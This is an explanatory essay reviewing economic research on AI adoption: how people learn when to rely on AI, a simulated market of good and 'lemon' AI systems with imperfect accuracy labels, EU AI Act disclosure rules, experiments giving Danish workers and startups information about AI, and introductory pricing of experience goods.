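Unlike most users, the participants who learned to divide mathematics questions between people and an AI found out at once whether each answer was right, saw results for both kinds of question, and had 60 rounds to learn from. Most experiments on people working with AI also give participants much less to learn from. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice.

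Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI to whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the margin of error included zero. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's answers were right. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

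Feedback also has to contain something that people can learn from. In three studies that recorded each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them when informative signals were available, but not otherwise. A bookkeeper could learn that a chatbot misreads invoices without dates, because she can see which invoices lack them. If the chatbot's mistakes depend on something she can't see, she can learn its average accuracy from prompt feedback, but not when to trust it.

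Ordinary experience with AI may not provide this kind of feedback. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make decisions about taking risks, waiting for money and sharing money, and then to predict what an AI would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI did not predict more accurately. People who let an AI decide for them may never compare its choice with the one they would have made. He, Shorrer and Xia show that misjudging an AI's choices in this way can lead people to delegate too much.

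The bookkeeper would get better feedback by testing the chatbot on last month's invoices, especially if she tried ten of them. Given the earlier 80% and 40% rates and a starting estimate of 25%, eight useful answers out of ten should raise her estimate to about 90%. Even if her estimate rose only half that much, it would reach 58%, well above the one third she needs to start using it.

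## A simulated market of good and bad AI systems

So far the bookkeeper has had only one chatbot to judge. Someone shopping for an AI tool usually finds many, and she may learn little about one from a bad experience with another. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market like this in *When Life Gives You AI* to see how people would cope. They controlled how many of the products were lemons, as in Akerlof's used-car market, and how much buyers could find out about each one.

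### Ten systems and thirty decisions

The researchers recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 yes-or-no decisions. Ten were about whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether the writer of a hotel review had really stayed at the hotel. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they then learned whether the answer was right. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about £0.10, and a wrong one earned nothing.

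The AI systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Erlei's team expected people to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies of the same tasks.

Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants did not know the number, only that it would stay the same. Ten new systems appeared after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

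Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others could also see each system's accuracy score, which was either about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the higher score, but so did one lemon in three, and participants knew this. Combining these two arrangements with three possible numbers of lemons gave six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw a second rating, for the quality of the data behind each system, which identified the lemons with high accuracy scores.

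The scores stand for results on a developer's test. Erlei and colleagues assume that lemons do much worse on new cases than on the test because of flaws in their training data. Even a lemon that scored 90% was right only 15% of the time when a participant used it.

### What a label is worth

An average participant who decides alone earns 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns her 27 coins on average, and a lemon earns her 4.5. With six lemons and no scores, she has a 40% chance of picking a good system, so delegating earns her an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than deciding alone.

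If she can see the scores, she can ignore the four low-scoring lemons. Four of the remaining six systems are good, which raises her chance of picking a good one to 67%. Delegating becomes worthwhile even though the systems haven't improved, because it now earns her an average of 0.67 × 27 + 0.33 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, 3 more than deciding alone.

The next table gives the same calculation for all three markets. Deciding alone is worth 16.5 coins in each.

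| Lemons among the ten systems | Value of a system picked at random | Value of a system with a high score | Value of a system known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 27 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 27 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 27 |

(These values follow from the accuracy rates. Some entries in the paper's own payoff table differ from them, though not the ones for six lemons.)

Without scores, the average participant should delegate only if at most four of the ten systems are lemons, but scores raise that limit to seven. An imperfect label can therefore keep delegation worthwhile in a fairly bad market, but when nine systems are lemons, even a high-scoring system is a lemon three times in four.

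The lemons in this market are unusually bad. They answer yes-or-no questions correctly only 15% of the time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Participants couldn't benefit by doing the opposite of what a lemon answered, because they had to delegate before seeing the answer. If the lemons had guessed at random, picking a system at random would have been worth 19.8 coins with six lemons and 16.2 with nine. Delegating would then have been the better choice in the first case and almost harmless in the second. The experiment's findings about over-adoption therefore depend on lemons that do worse than guessing.

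### What people did

| Lemons among the ten systems | Share of decisions delegated | Best share without scores | Best share with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The second column combines the groups with and without scores. The best shares are for someone who is right 55% of the time. People delegated less when lemons were more common, but they adjusted far too little. They under-used AI when there were three lemons and over-used it when there were nine.

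Participants' beliefs were wrong in the same way. Erlei and colleagues asked them twice during each task how many of the ten systems they thought were lemons. Participants guessed too high when there were three and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses did not significantly improve.

Participants could learn the number of lemons from experience more easily in some markets than in others. Someone without scores who delegated ten decisions would typically see about seven right answers with three lemons, four or five with six, and two with nine. Seven right answers in ten are about 160 times as likely with three lemons as with nine, but only about 3.5 times as likely with three as with six. A participant could therefore rule out the worst market quickly and still be unsure whether delegating was worthwhile. Participants who saw scores could work out the number more easily, because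 two in three lemons had low scores, so four low scores meant six lemons. Even so, they matched their delegation to the market no better than participants without scores did.

Even without scores, people learned something from experience. By the paper's estimates, the odds that a participant delegated roughly doubled over the 30 decisions in the market with three lemons, and fell by about a third in the market with nine. In the three-lemon market, someone who delegated half the time at first would end up delegating about two thirds of the time, when she should have delegated every time. The rise is mild evidence against a belief trap, since trapped people would have delegated less and less. However, a few people could have given up early even though the average rose.

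Because the systems changed after every decision, participants also couldn't learn which brands to trust. The experiment is more like choosing from an app store full of unknown products than choosing among a few famous chatbots, where one good experience with a product is some reason to expect another.

### Better choices but no more use

Scores had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. The next table compares the measured gain with a rough prediction that assumes people delegated as often as they did but always chose a high-scoring system.

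| Lemons among the ten systems | Predicted gain per ten decisions | Measured gain per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 coins | 36.4 coins |
| 6 | 29 coins | 23.8 coins |
| 9 | 11 coins | 8.0 coins (not significant) |

The measured gains have margins of error of 11 to 14 coins, so all three are compatible with the predictions. With nine lemons, people delegated so rarely, and a high score meant so little, that the experiment could easily have missed the entire predicted gain.

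Erlei and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit partly to participants using the scores poorly when lemons were common. Their estimates suggest that this failure was modest; the scores helped less mainly because they were less informative. Someone who always picks a high-scoring system cuts her odds of getting a lemon by two-thirds, whatever the number of lemons. Participants who saw scores cut theirs by about 60% with six lemons and 55% with nine. With nine lemons, they also looked up the scores of more systems before choosing.

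The paper also states that the scores almost entirely made up for a doubling of lemons, which overstates the effect in its own figures. Going from three lemons to six cost participants without scores about 39 coins per ten decisions, and adding scores recovered about 25 of them.

The six-lemon market is the most important case for under-adoption. Scores should have taken the average participant from never delegating to always delegating, but the share of decisions delegated barely changed. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate increase, but not one that large. Information about quality helped people who were already willing to use AI, and there is no sign that it persuaded others to use it.

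### Turning down a system known to be good

The group with full information had the easiest choice, because the ratings identified the one good system among the ten, which was right 90% of the time. Participants in this group still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Compared with delegating everything, this cost them an average of 147 coins, or about £0.49, over the 30 decisions.

That is close to the 60% that people delegated with three lemons, when they couldn't be sure of getting a good system. The comparison is imperfect, because seeing nine bad systems on the screen may put people off the tenth, and with only 30 people the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. But it suggests that much of the under-use in the three-lemon market would have remained if participants had known which systems were good, since people who did know still did not delegate about four decisions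 in ten.

Participants may have kept the cases they thought were easy. If so, they were poor judges of which cases were easy. A loss of 147 coins implies that they were right on only about half of the decisions they kept, assuming the good system performed as designed.

Risk aversion, which Erlei and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the low use, can't explain this result. Both options pay either 30 coins or nothing, and the AI offers the better chance of winning, so people should prefer it whatever their appetite for risk. Participants' own ratings of that appetite also did not predict how often they delegated.

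Overconfidence is a better explanation. A person trying to maximize her earnings should turn down the good system only if she thinks she is more than 90% likely to be right herself. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this kind of overconfidence in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes after seeing an AI's estimate of the chance that the statement was true.

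When the AI was confident, people with its help were right less often than they would have been by simply following it. They might have underrated the AI or overrated their own hunches. Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a fact-checker's own hunch is that it's false. If her hunches are right 60% of the time and draw on different evidence from the AI's, she should divide the odds by 1.5. That leaves 6 to 1, so she should answer "true". If she believes her hunches are right 95% of the time, she divides by 19 instead, which leaves 9 to 19, and she overrules the AI even though she has judged its accuracy correctly.

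Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants, on average, gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own impressions. At least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly.

This finding may not hold for every kind of work. Agarwal and colleagues note that it contrasts starkly with earlier research, some of it Agarwal's own, that attributed the same under-response to too little confidence in the AI. The finding also doesn't establish what happened in the market experiment, because Erlei and colleagues did not measure confidence. Some of their results do fit it, since people who were more familiar with a task delegated less, and so did people who were more interested in technology, which is not what you would expect if people had a general fear of AI. Confident participants also delegated less in the experiment by Biswas and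 colleagues.

If overconfidence is the reason, it persisted even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Erlei and colleagues suggest two other explanations, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI. Some people may also have felt that a paid study required them to do some of the work. Making a decision herself cost an average participant about £0.035, and someone who would happily give that up to judge a hotel review herself is not under-adopting.

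The explanations call for different remedies. If the bookkeeper believes she matches 99% of invoices correctly but actually matches 93%, a chatbot that matches 96% will seem less accurate to her than she is. Proof of the chatbot's accuracy won't change her mind, but a count of her own mistakes might.

Overconfidence also does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people. They then calculated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best policy would still leave some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

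### Why sellers reveal less than theory predicts

In theory, sellers might label their own products through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five AI tools for tax questions are right 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and buyers know this range but not which tool is which. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect 70% from each tool, so the sellers of the best two gain by publishing their results. Buyers now expect 60% from the three silent tools, so the seller of the 70% tool publishes too. That lowers expectations of the last two to 55%, and the seller of the 60% tool follows. Buyers can then infer that the one remaining silent seller has the worst tool.

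Unravelling depends on buyers being able to verify the results and on sellers being able to publish them for free. Suppose a trustworthy test costs a seller as much as it would gain if buyers rated its tool 12 points higher. The sellers of the 90% and 80% tools still publish, but the seller of the 70% tool would gain only 10 points and stays silent. Buyers then expect 60% from each of the three remaining tools, so they underrate the 70% tool. Unravelling also fails if buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign.

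Erlei and colleagues review research showing that, in practice, sellers often publish selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make their products hard to compare. AI developers can easily be selective because they have so many tests to choose from. The seller of a lemon has as much reason to publish a high score as the seller of a good system. Even if every seller in the experimental market published its test score, buyers would have only the imperfect label.

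The label was also more reliable than a real one might be, since exactly one lemon in three had a high score and buyers knew it. If developers tuned their products to the test, more lemons would get high scores. In the six-lemon market, the average participant should stop delegating once about 58% of lemons have high scores. Buyers who didn't know that high scores had become easier to get would keep delegating and lose money, while buyers who suspected it might also ignore accurate scores.

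### What other markets suggest about labels

Governments have had some success with compulsory labels in other markets. Studies summarised by Erlei and colleagues found that prominent hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and moved customers towards the better ones. Producers of healthier food tended to publish nutritional information voluntarily while others often did not, and compulsory labels changed what people bought. Public report cards on health-care providers influenced patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to avoid riskier patients. An AI developer could similarly improve its published results by choosing easier tasks.

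Certification by an outside body removes some of the seller's control. In experiments, buyers paid much more for quality that a credible third party had verified. But a certificate can still cover the wrong thing. In the market experiment, a good system was good for everybody, so a label could establish whether it was good for any given buyer. Real buyers also face shared uncertainty about their own tasks, which a certificate can't remove.

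Developers of AI models often publish benchmark scores, along with "model cards" that describe a model's purpose, test results and shortcomings. Erlei and colleagues report that these disclosures vary widely in how informative and usable they are. A benchmark score measures how often a model succeeded on one set of tasks. In the experiment, a low score always meant a lemon, but a real model that does badly on graduate-level physics may still write good household letters. Separate scores for each kind of task, which Gans recommends, would be more useful.

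Labels don't need to be very detailed. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also tried a "stoplight" version, which showed people one of three estimates instead of the AI's exact one. People were about as accurate with this version as with the exact estimate, and significantly more accurate with either than with no help from the AI. That test concerned single answers, so it only indirectly supports simple labels on whole products. Erlei and colleagues recommend standard templates that sellers can't easily manipulate, with the information shown when a person decides whether to use the AI instead of in a separate document.

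The experiment can't show how sellers would respond to such rules, since prices and the number of lemons were fixed. That response may matter more than the effect on buyers' choices. Participants earned about the same with three lemons and imperfect scores as with nine lemons and full information. If a label drove even some lemons off the market, it could do a lot of good even if it left buyers with incomplete information.

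### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose a lot, but very little of it would help consumers judge how well a product works. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, developers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, although systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

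The Commission expects people who know that they are dealing with an AI to "calibrate their trust". But someone who knows this still has to guess how often the AI is wrong, and none of these duties requires anyone to tell her. If she already expects too little of AI, the notice may make her less willing to rely on a good answer.

A separate part of the law does require developers to state accuracy, but only for "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses who can get a loan. Under the Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for such a system must state how accurate it is, by what measures, and which foreseeable circumstances could change its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it works for particular groups of people.

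These instructions go to "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use the system. A bank would learn how accurate its loan software is, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant.

These duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws. One stated reason is that the technical standards companies need to comply are late. Most high-risk systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design.

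The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a similar division for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers must explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that want to build products on it, but they only have to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. The bookkeeper would learn almost nothing from that summary about how the model handles invoices. Matching invoices is also not among the Commission's examples of high-risk uses, so she would probably get no statement of accuracy even after 2027.

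## Two experiments that told people what AI can do

Benchmark scores and the notices European law requires won't show the bookkeeper how much time a chatbot would save on her invoices. Researchers have tested what happens when people do get facts of this kind. They use an information treatment, which means showing facts to a randomly chosen group to see whether beliefs and behaviour change.

In one of the two main experiments, Danish workers who saw estimates of the time ChatGPT could save them did not use it more. In the other, startup founders who saw how other companies had reorganised their work around AI found many more uses for it, and their companies earned more.

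### What Danish workers already expected

Humlum and Vestergaard, in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They worked with Statistics Denmark, which invited about 100,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024 and got complete answers from about 18,000. ChatGPT was then about a year old, and its free version ran on GPT-3.5. At that time, 41% of these workers had used it for work.

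Workers considered six typical tasks in their occupation. Accountants, for example, considered preparing tax returns. For each task, they judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needed without lowering the quality. Later in the survey, they answered the same question about themselves. These answers give at least a rough measure of what people expect of a chatbot, which browsing records can't provide.

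Workers who had never used ChatGPT thought it could halve the time for 30.6% of tasks, and workers who had used it said 32.6%. If low expectations were the main thing keeping people from using ChatGPT, as in a simple belief trap, the gap should have been much wider. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, yet they expected about as much from it.

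However, women were unsure of their answers for 59% of tasks, compared with 48% for men. The question was also coarse, since a person can believe that ChatGPT halves the time a task takes and still doubt that she could get it to do so. And Statistics Denmark doesn't allow payments that depend on people's answers, so nobody had a financial reason to think hard about them.

Workers' use of ChatGPT was only loosely related to how much time they expected it to save. Men had used it for 23% of the tasks where they thought it could halve the time and 8% of the others, compared with 13% and 4% for women. Workers told Humlum and Vestergaard that they planned to use ChatGPT in the next two weeks for only about 23% of the tasks where they saw a large time saving. Leaving out tasks that weren't due in that time raises the share only to about 29%. Among people who had never used ChatGPT, the share was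 3.3%.

### Changing beliefs without changing use

About 6,000 workers then saw a page that compared their ratings with experts' ratings and gave a one- or two-sentence explanation for each task. Another 6,000 saw only a summary of their own answers.

The term "experts" is loose here, because Humlum and Vestergaard had a GPT model rate the tasks. They found that its ratings matched their own on all 66, and they checked the ratings with industry specialists and technology experts in Denmark. Nobody timed the workers with and without ChatGPT, so a worker who disagreed with the ratings may have been right about her own job.

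Some workers had started out more optimistic than the experts, so the estimates were less favorable than they had expected. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore measured how the effect varied with how far each worker's initial ratings were from the experts'. The next table compares the effect on a worker who had underrated ChatGPT on all six tasks with the effect on one who had agreed with the experts overall. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

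| Share of the worker's tasks | Average without the estimates | Difference made by the estimates, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks ChatGPT could halve her time | 30.9% | +14.9 | +12.5 to +17.3 |
| She still thinks so two weeks later | 26.5% | +8.7 | +4.0 to +13.4 |
| She plans to use ChatGPT | 10.4% | +1.4 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| She used ChatGPT in those two weeks | 7.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 to +2.2 |

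Workers moved about 15% of the way towards the experts' view, and more than half of that change remained two weeks later. Their use of ChatGPT did not detectably rise.

Even the change in beliefs was modest. Seeing the experts' estimates also lowered workers' expectations by about 2 points, whatever they had thought before, perhaps because they suspected the experts of being too optimistic. So someone who had underrated ChatGPT on just one of the six tasks hardly changed her mind. The experts had also estimated savings for the average worker, and a person could accept that estimate without expecting to save as much herself. Many workers did expect to save less than average, mostly because of their own expertise or because they worried about errors.

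At first, women's beliefs moved 22% of the way to the experts' view, compared with 9% for men. Women who had underrated ChatGPT also planned to use it somewhat more. Two weeks later, the change in beliefs was down to about 8% for both sexes, and neither group was using ChatGPT more.

### How much the Danish result rules out

Among workers who did not see the estimates, those who agreed with the experts planned to use ChatGPT for 18.1 percentage points more of their tasks than those who had underrated it on all six. If beliefs affect use as strongly as this difference suggests, the estimates, which closed 14.9% of the gap in beliefs, should have raised planned use by 0.181 × 14.9, or about 2.7 points. The measured rise was 1.4 points, but its range reaches 3.9, so the true effect could easily be 2.7, as Humlum and Vestergaard point out.

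The same calculation predicts that actual use would rise by about 1.5 points. Only 4,051 workers from the two groups completed the follow-up survey, and their answers rule out a rise above about 2.2 points. The experiment was therefore too small to detect the expected effect of beliefs on use, even if every worker had been free to act on their beliefs.

The experiment does show that a single page of time estimates won't create many new users. On average, even workers who had been wrong about all six tasks came to expect a large saving on less than one more task than before, and workers planned to use ChatGPT for fewer than a quarter of such tasks. Together, these figures imply very little extra use, so the experiment is good evidence against this kind of message but weak evidence that beliefs don't matter. A far more convincing message might have raised use.

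### What workers said was stopping them

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for upcoming tasks they thought it could speed up. Workers could give several reasons. The most common were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. The reasons varied widely by occupation.

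| Occupation | Tasks with a large expected saving but no plan to use ChatGPT | Need training | Employer restrictions | Confidential data | Less enjoyable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisors | 82% | 33% | 61% | 20% | 7% |
| Accountants | 65% | 58% | 32% | 30% | 7% |
| Teachers | 61% | 66% | 5% | 18% | 24% |
| Customer service | 49% | 37% | 16% | 31% | 21% |
| Software developers | 35% | 25% | 48% | 27% | 10% |

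(The first column covers tasks that workers expected to do in the next two weeks. The others give the reasons for not planning to use ChatGPT for them.)

A financial advisor whose bank forbids ChatGPT isn't making a mistake by avoiding it at work, and learning more about its accuracy wouldn't allow her to use it. The bank may be making a mistake if its rule is stricter than its clients' privacy requires. For a teacher who thinks ChatGPT would make her job less enjoyable, that is a real drawback, and she isn't under-adopting if it outweighs the time saved.

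The need for training is harder to interpret because anyone can type a question into ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard cite earlier research in which workers saved a lot of time after minimal training. Some workers may have been reluctant to try ChatGPT and given lack of training as the reason, since 51% of those who had never used it said they needed training, compared with about 30% of those who had. But the users who said they needed training already knew how to open ChatGPT, so they were probably unsure how to fit it into their work.

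Workers' answers in the experiment suggest that lifting employers' restrictions would not have been enough. The estimates led some workers to expect a large saving, but they still did not plan to use ChatGPT. About 50% of the women in this group said they needed training, and 24% mentioned restrictions. Among the men, 44% mentioned training and 43% restrictions. These reasons are self-reported, however, and workers who prefer their old routine may find it easier to mention a lack of training.

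### Showing startups where AI could help

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave a different kind of information to people with much more control over their work. They ran their experiment in a global online programme for 515 fast-growing startups. Buteau, in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, reports that 255 received the treatment and 260 did not. Just over half had launched a product before the programme, about a third had revenue, and the median team had four people.

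Both groups were meant to have the same access to AI and the same technical skill, so every startup received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and tools and three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed mainly in a weekly one-hour workshop. The comparison group studied general methods for building a company, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea. The treated group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of each process before and after.

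One of those companies, FazeShift, handles the kind of work the bookkeeper does every Friday. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, collecting customers' payments usually takes eight steps, with clerks moving information between spreadsheets, accounting software and the bank's website. FazeShift had AI gather the records, match them and send the emails, while people dealt with the cases the AI flagged.

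Nielsen explains why the whole process matters with an example. If a job has ten equally long steps and AI doubles the speed of one, the job takes 95% as long as before. A worker could correctly believe both that ChatGPT halves the time for a task and that this would barely shorten her week.

Kim and colleagues call the difficulty of finding good uses for AI the "mapping problem", which they define as "discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process". It differs from the low expectations that cause a belief trap. A founder may think highly of AI and use it every day to write emails, but never consider that it could collect her payments, so she has no opinion about that use to correct. The bookkeeper in the abstention trap example, by contrast, had considered using her chatbot for invoices and decided against it.

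### What the startups gained

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 on average instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Business tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Had paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
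| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Buteau reports that both groups used AI about equally for writing, research and drafting sales messages. The workshops therefore seem to have shown founders uses that they did not find on their own.

The 11-point rise in the share of startups with paying customers is an 18% increase, which implies that about 61% of the comparison startups had paying customers. With about 255 startups in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. By the same calculation, the 4.7-point difference in product launches could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for how far each startup had progressed before the programme would probably narrow both margins.

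The revenue figure is harder to judge because a few companies can earn most of a group's revenue. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, describes one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue in the ten weeks. Suppose 255 startups would otherwise have earned an average of $2,000 each. If twelve of them earned an extra $40,000 each and the other 243 gained nothing, the group's average would nearly double.

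The gains were largest at the 90th percentile of revenue and above. In a group of 255, that is about 25 companies, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one or two lucky ones. But a typical founder shouldn't expect "1.9 times the revenue". In *The Mapping Problem*, a set of notes on the paper and its appendix, the blogger thinkingaides mentions a chart in which 48.1% of the comparison startups and 46.6% of the treated ones had any revenue. If the chart shows the end of the programme, the workshops helped the best companies earn more without increasing the share that earned anything. That would be hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers.

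Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This estimate divides the same revenue gain among the 2.7 additional uses that the treated startups found (1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9), so it isn't separate evidence. It assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses. If they also raised it by making founders more ambitious, each use added less than 26%.

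The planned main outcomes also deserve more weight than the most striking one. The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025) by Kim and colleagues, lists three main outcomes, which are the number of AI uses, an index of the company's progress, and whether the company was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue and demand for capital were secondary. The workshops ran in September and October 2025 and the paper is dated March 2026, so it was too early to measure survival.

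The number of AI uses has its own weakness because founders reported their uses themselves. According to the registration, the workshops encouraged the treated founders to apply AI throughout their companies. Hearing this every week gave them a reason to report more uses. Human reviewers removed invalid and repeated entries, which would address inflated counts but not uses that founders in the comparison group forgot to report. The gains in customers and revenue are less open to this problem, though founders reported those too.

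The researchers did not measure the quality of the startups' work. thinkingaides describes a company that replaced a part-time designer with AI, and worries that nobody would be left to catch the AI's mistakes. Ten weeks of higher revenue could hide problems that customers discover later.

### Why the results differ

| | Danish workers | Startups |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether ChatGPT could halve the time for each of six tasks | How other companies had reorganised whole processes around AI |
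| Exposure | One page of a survey | A one-hour workshop each week |
| Freedom to act | Often limited by an employer | Founders ran the company |
| Participants | Employees in 11 occupations | Founders who had joined a programme offering AI training |
| AI available | ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 in the free version | Leading models of late 2025 |
| Results measured | After two weeks | Over about ten weeks |

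Any of these differences could explain why one treatment worked and the other didn't, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The two results therefore don't show that worked examples are more effective than estimates, since a single page of examples might also have had no effect on the Danish workers.

Still, the content of the information probably mattered. A time estimate indicates whether ChatGPT could help with a task. The Danish workers mostly had a view on that already, and even those who expected to save a lot of time rarely planned to use ChatGPT. The startups' examples covered where to use AI and what to change around it.

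The comparison startups had three hours of technical training a week and still found fewer uses for AI than the treated startups. According to Nielsen, the gains were not limited to founders with technical backgrounds. The Danish workers who said they needed training may therefore have needed to see how a colleague had reorganised their work more than they needed a lesson in writing prompts. This is only a guess, because nobody offered them workshops like these. They could sign up for a sheet of ways to use ChatGPT in their own tasks, and the time estimates did not significantly increase their interest in it.

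Freedom to act must also have mattered. A founder with a team of four can change how the company bills its customers by next week. An accountant at a large firm may need permission from her manager, the technology department and the client. She also has less to gain, because her employer keeps most of the benefit when she works faster. But many Danish workers could have acted and didn't. Among teachers who held back from ChatGPT despite expecting it to save them a lot of time, only 5% mentioned employer restrictions.

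Founders who join a programme with AI training have already decided that AI is worth their time. They resemble the buyers in the simulated market who needed no persuading and used the labels to choose better systems. The workshops showed that people who already use AI can be missing a lot of its value, but provide little evidence on how to persuade someone who doesn't use it.

The Danish survey asked employees about their jobs, and the startup experiment measured the performance of companies, so neither studied ordinary consumers. A person at home faces no employer restrictions, so she could act on a time estimate more easily than the Danish workers. But she has no weekly workshop, no investors to impress and no revenue to show whether a new method works. Household chores are also usually less connected than the steps of a business, so reorganising them may help less.

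For the bookkeeper, the closest equivalent to the startup treatment would be a demonstration of the whole Friday job, from downloading the bank statement to chasing late payers, on records as untidy as hers. That would give her both a use to consider and some evidence about quality. In the Danish treatment, she would read a sentence saying that a chatbot can halve the time it takes to match invoices, which she may well believe and still go on matching them by hand.

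### Knowing what AI can do and not wanting it

Someone can believe an AI is capable and still not want to hand work to it. Buteau's *ai delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a June 2026 working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 startup founders. It suggests that adoption depends as much on how willing founders are to delegate as on what they believe AI can do. A founder might, for example, keep an assistant out of loyalty even if she thought an AI could do the job. Better information about the AI's quality would not change that decision, and it would not have helped the participants in the simulated market who turned down a system they knew was right 90% of the time.

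## Free access and subsidised trials

The Danish workers who read how much time ChatGPT could save them did not use it more. A seller or a government can also correct low expectations by making the first use cheap enough that people try the technology and find out for themselves how useful it is.

### Why sellers charge doubters less

*Optimal Pricing of Experience Goods* (Shapiro, 1983) examines how a monopolist should set prices over time when buyers initially misjudge a product's quality and learn by using it. The thesis behind the article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), gives the argument in detail.

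Suppose 100 people could use an AI tool for two months. Its value to them is spread evenly from $0 to $20 a month, but each person assumes it is worth half its true value to them until they have used it for a month. Each user costs the seller $6 a month, and everyone pays the same price.

A seller who cared only about the first month would charge $8. Twenty people would buy, and the seller would earn $2 from each. By the second month those 20 would know the tool is worth at least $16 to them, so the seller could charge $16. The next table compares this plan with two cheaper introductory offers.

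| First price | People who buy | Profit in month 1 | Second price | Profit in month 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | 20 | $40.00 | $16 | $200 | $240.00 |
| $7.00 | 30 | $30.00 | $14 | $240 | $270.00 |
| $6.50 | 35 | $17.50 | $13 | $245 | $262.50 |

The seller does best by charging $7 and then doubling the price. Cutting the first price to $6.50 would win five more customers, but it would reduce the first month's profit by $12.50 and raise the second month's by only $5.

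If everyone had known the tool's worth from the start, the seller would have charged $13 and had 35 users. Under the seller's best plan, five of those people never discover what the tool would have done for them. Shapiro concludes that low expectations leave people worse off in the long run as well as at the start. The lasting harm in this example is small, and it would shrink if customers stayed for twelve months instead of two, because the seller would then recruit about 34 people. Monopoly pricing excludes far more people, since 70 value the tool above its $6 cost but only 35 would buy it at $13.

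The order of prices reverses when buyers expect too much. If all 100 people think a tool is worth $20 a month but it is worth $10, the seller charges $20 in the first month and $10 in the second. When some buyers are keener than others, the seller gradually lowers the price to reach less keen people who have not yet tried the tool, then raises it to the normal level once too few of them are left. Shapiro shows that sales from then on are the same as if nobody had been misled. Sellers therefore have a reason to correct expectations that are too low, but buyers whose expectations are too high have to buy the tool to find out.

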